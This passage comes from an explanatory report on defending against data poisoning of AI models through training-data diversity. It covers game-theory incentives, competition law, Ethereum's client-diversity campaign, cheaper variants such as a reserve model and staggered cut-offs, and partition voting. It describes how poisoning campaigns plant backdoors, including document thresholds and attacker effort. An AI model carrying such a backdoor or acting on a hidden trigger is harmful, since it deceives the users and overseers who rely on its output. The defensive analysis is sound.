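Repeating the remaining text also can't restore a fact that appeared only in the text the developer gave up. And if the remaining text contains any poison, the model trains on it again with every pass.

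### Why each developer would prefer that another one move

Suppose developers A and B each gain 4 if their data do not overlap, perhaps because customers will pay more for two models that can check each other. Only one of them needs to move to different data, which costs that developer 3. If both move, their data still do not overlap, but each pays 3.

| | B stays | B moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stays | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 4, B gets 1 |
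| A moves | A gets 1, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A and B would each rather move than have neither move, but each would much prefer that the other moved, so both may wait. If neither can predict the other, the balanced strategy is for each to move with probability 1/4. Moving is always worth 1, and staying is worth 4 if the other moves and nothing otherwise, so it averages 4 × 1/4, also 1. There is then a 56% chance that neither moves.

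If moving costs 6 instead, a developer that moves ends up 2 worse off, so neither moves. But if one did, the two developers together would gain 8, or 2 after the cost.

The problem gets worse when there are more rivals. Suppose three other developers also stay on the common data. If A moves, customers can pair A's model with any of the others, so B and the three rivals gain 4 each without giving anything up. The five developers together gain 20, but A gets only 4 of that and gives up 6, so it still loses 2. A may also lose more than this, because customers can compare its weaker model with those of four developers that gave up nothing. Those four still share their data, so one campaign could still backdoor all their models.

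Someone would therefore have to pay A more than 2. B could pay 3, leaving each of them 1 better off than if nobody moved. A government or a large customer could pay instead, which makes sense if much of the benefit goes to the models' users rather than their developers.

### Whether competitors may divide the sources

The obvious solution, an agreement about who uses which data, could be illegal. Article 101 of the EU's main competition treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that "share markets or sources of supply". American courts treat an agreement between competitors to divide customers or territories as illegal without asking whether it did any harm. They could treat an agreement to divide suppliers the same way.

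The risk is clearest for text that developers buy. If five developers agreed on which of them would license each publisher's archive, every publisher would have one bidder instead of five and would probably be paid less. Public web pages are different because one developer's crawl doesn't stop another from using the same page, but an agreement not to use them could still limit how good the competing models become. No court seems to have decided a case about dividing training data among competitors.

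A safety purpose would not necessarily protect the developers. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. EU law allows some restrictive agreements, but only if the companies show that the agreement improves products or technology, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains.

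Developers face much less legal risk if each chooses its data alone. A customer can also ask for a model trained on different data, and a legislature can require diversity or create an exemption. It would be much riskier for developers to meet and divide forums and archives among themselves, even if an independent body ran the meeting.

### Ethereum's campaign for different software

Supporters of the proposal can point to Ethereum as a precedent for persuading competitors to diversify. Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of transactions. Operators called validators, who put down deposits and vote on what goes into the record, can choose among several programs, called clients, which separate teams write to the same specification.

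The record becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the deposits agree. If a client used by validators with more than a third of the deposits fails, the network can't make new entries final. If the client's share is more than two-thirds, some bugs could make a false record final. Campaigners therefore publish estimates of each client's share and press large operators to switch.

Prysm, one of the clients that handle voting, fell from about two-thirds of validators in early 2022 to less than half by the end of that year. Geth, the most popular client for processing transactions, fell from about 84% in January 2024 to roughly 50% about a year later. These are estimates, because validators don't have to report which software they run.

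In January 2024, a bug in Nethermind, a competitor of Geth, stopped validators that used it from processing new blocks correctly. Only about 8% of validators used Nethermind, and the network kept finalizing its record while they installed a fix. A similar bug in Geth would have affected far more than two-thirds of validators.

Diversity has also helped against attacks. In 2016 someone crashed many computers running Geth by making them run out of memory, while those running a client called Parity kept going. The attacker then exploited operations that the network's rules had priced too low, which slowed every client because they all followed the same rules. The network's developers had to change the rules. Training sets likewise share a weakness if every AI developer depends on the same code archive.

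A validator loses much less by switching clients than a developer does by giving up data. The client programs are free and are all supposed to produce exactly the same results, so the validator loses little beyond the time it takes to install and learn a new one. A developer who gives up data gets a different model, possibly a worse one, and finds out whether it is worse only after an expensive training run.

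Ethereum also penalises validators more heavily when many of them fail at the same time, so each has a selfish reason to avoid the most popular client. AI developers face no comparable penalty for sharing a backdoor. The Ethereum case is therefore good evidence that publishing market shares and pressing large users to switch can work when doing so is easy, but weak evidence that developers would accept a permanent loss of quality.

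### Cheaper versions

Several weaker versions of the proposal would cost less, mainly because they ask fewer developers to give anything up.

| Version | Poison it stops | Poison it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reserve model on separate, vetted data | Campaigns confined to the ordinary web | Poison in the vetted sources or in post-training data |
| Buyers pair models with little overlap | Campaigns that reached only one of the two | Anything in sources that both developers use |
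| Staggered cut-off dates | Campaigns that began after the earlier date | Older or long-running campaigns |
| Vetted common core, different remainders | Campaigns confined to one remainder | Anything that gets through the vetting |
| Separate partitions and a vote | Campaigns confined to a minority of partitions | Poison spread across most partitions |

### One reserve model

In the example with A and B, only one developer had to change its training data. A government or a group of companies could pay for a single model trained on separate data, use it to check other models, and switch to it if anyone discovered a shared backdoor. Competitors would not have to agree on who uses which data.

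The reserve model would probably be weaker, so it would miss some ordinary mistakes that a better reviewer would catch. This may be acceptable if its main job is to detect when a coding agent has inserted a command to download an unknown program. It could also run alongside a stronger reviewer.

The developers of the openly licensed collection chose sources for their licences rather than their resistance to poison, so it may be a weaker starting point than it looks. Over 42% of Comma's training text came from StackExchange, wikis, public code and discussions on GitHub, all of which accept contributions from outsiders. Comma was also trained on the StackExchange and Wikimedia text six times. Another 9% came from Common Crawl, although the team had checked the licences of the largest sites by hand.

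Removing all of these sources and YouTube transcripts would leave roughly 325 billion tokens, about half of them from patents. A model trained on that would learn a lot about law and science but very little about modern programming. The reserve's developers could add code from projects whose maintainers review every change, but this would bring back some of the overlap with other models' training data.

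Developers would have to be equally careful in post-training. If they used another company's model to write examples, their own models could pick up its faults. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by language models because its legal status was unclear, and doing the same would be sensible here.

### Buyers who pair models with little overlap

A company that already pays for two models can choose a pair whose developers use different data. This requires no new training and doesn't reduce quality, unless the company chooses a worse model because it is more different. The two models can also compensate for each other's weaknesses, as in the earlier example of comments and PDFs.

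Buyers cannot see the overlap from the published summaries or benchmark results. A buyer with a large contract could ask both developers to do the marker count described earlier. It would be easier to ask whether either model was built from the other or trained on its outputs, and the answer could immediately rule out some bad pairs.

Even a well-chosen pair will nearly always have public code in common. But this version gives developers a reason to differ. If buyers together offered more than 2 extra for a model trained on separate data, developer A would gain by switching, even at a cost of 6.

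### Staggered cut-off dates

Developers could also stop collecting text at different times. The Pravda network grew from 37 English-language articles in Common Crawl to about 40,000 in a year. A developer who stopped in 2024 would have had far fewer of these articles than any backdoor threshold measured so far, while one who stopped in 2025 could have had far more.

If one developer's data always end a year before another's, defenders have a year to discover a new poisoning campaign before the slower developer trains on it. If they miss it, the slower developer's next model will be trained on the same pages and share the backdoor. Staggering the cutoff dates also doesn't protect against poisoned text that was already online before the earlier date.

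The developer gives up some of the model's knowledge of recent events and software. Longpre and colleagues trained models on versions of the same dataset from different years and found that the models did worse on material from other periods, even after substantial fine-tuning. The effect was stronger in larger models. A search tool can supply recent facts, but it also gives attackers another way to get a trigger into the model's input.

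Developers might accept older data more readily for a reserve model than for their main product. They could also keep the main model current and hold back only the riskiest recent material, such as comments and newly registered sites, until someone has had time to examine it.

### A vetted common core

In this version, developers share a carefully checked core collection, and each adds different text of its own. The core could include material that no developer wants to do without, such as Wikipedia and major code libraries, and the developers could split the cost of checking it.

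Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of getting a backdoor through the core and a 20% chance through each developer's remainder. If two developers used the same remainder, the chance that both models were backdoored would be about 21%. With separate remainders and independent risks, it is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = about 5%.

If the vetting is worse and the core's risk is 10%, separate remainders give a total risk of about 14%. Most of that risk then comes from the core, so developers should focus on it first. The true figure would be higher if an attacker targeted both remainders, as in the example of the ten sources.

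Reading documents one at a time is unlikely to be enough, because a few hundred fluent poisoned pages can go unnoticed among billions. Vetting how text gets into a source would be more practical. A developer could take only Wikipedia edits that have stood for several weeks and only code changes that a trusted maintainer has approved. This would not stop a patient attacker who becomes a trusted contributor.

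### Separate partitions and a vote

A single developer can apply the idea internally by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a vote among their outputs. In 2021 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved that this method, which they called Deep Partition Aggregation, can withstand a limited amount of poisoned data.

Their method assigns each training example to a partition by a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself. Adding one poisoned example therefore changes one partition and leaves the other models exactly as they were. Suppose five models vote on whether to approve a piece of code, and the result is four to one. If an attacker completely controls one partition, at worst one of the four changes sides, and the vote is still three to two. An attacker who controls two partitions can reverse it. In general, a decision is safe against

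(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) ÷ 2

corrupted partitions, rounded down. The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, which is rare among defences.

However, the guarantee depends on how many partitions are poisoned, and a single poisoned example is enough for a partition to count as lost. An attacker on the open web plants hundreds of documents, and a random division spreads them over all five partitions, so the guarantee no longer applies.

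The vote may still help in practice, because a few poisoned documents don't plant a backdoor. If each of the five models needs 250, the attacker needs about 1,250. At the earlier inclusion rate, that means roughly 930,000 attempts to post comments instead of 186,000. This follows the familiar rule that separating data can multiply an attacker's work only by the number of parts. But because the data is divided randomly, all five models reach the threshold at about the same time, so a campaign large enough to win the vote will probably have compromised nearly every model.

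Dividing the data by type of source would work better against a poisoning campaign that uses only one type. If only one partition contained blog comments, poisoned comments could corrupt only one model. But the models would have very uneven abilities, since one trained entirely on old books couldn't review code. Dividing by website is a compromise, but a campaign that posts on thousands of sites would still reach every partition.

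The main drawback is that each model sees only a fifth of the text. Ensembles can use limited text efficiently. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, four models together predicted unseen text better than one wider model using the same amount of compute. But those four models all trained on the same data, so poisoned text would reach all of them. Averaging their predictions is also riskier than voting, because one compromised model that is extremely confident can outweigh the rest.

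Voting suits short decisions, such as whether to approve a change or run a command. It is harder to apply to essays or whole programs, because five models will rarely produce the same text. A developer could therefore let its best model do the work and use smaller models from separate partitions only to vote on whether to allow dangerous actions. A backdoor could still make the main model propose a malicious command, but the command would run only if most of the smaller models approved it.
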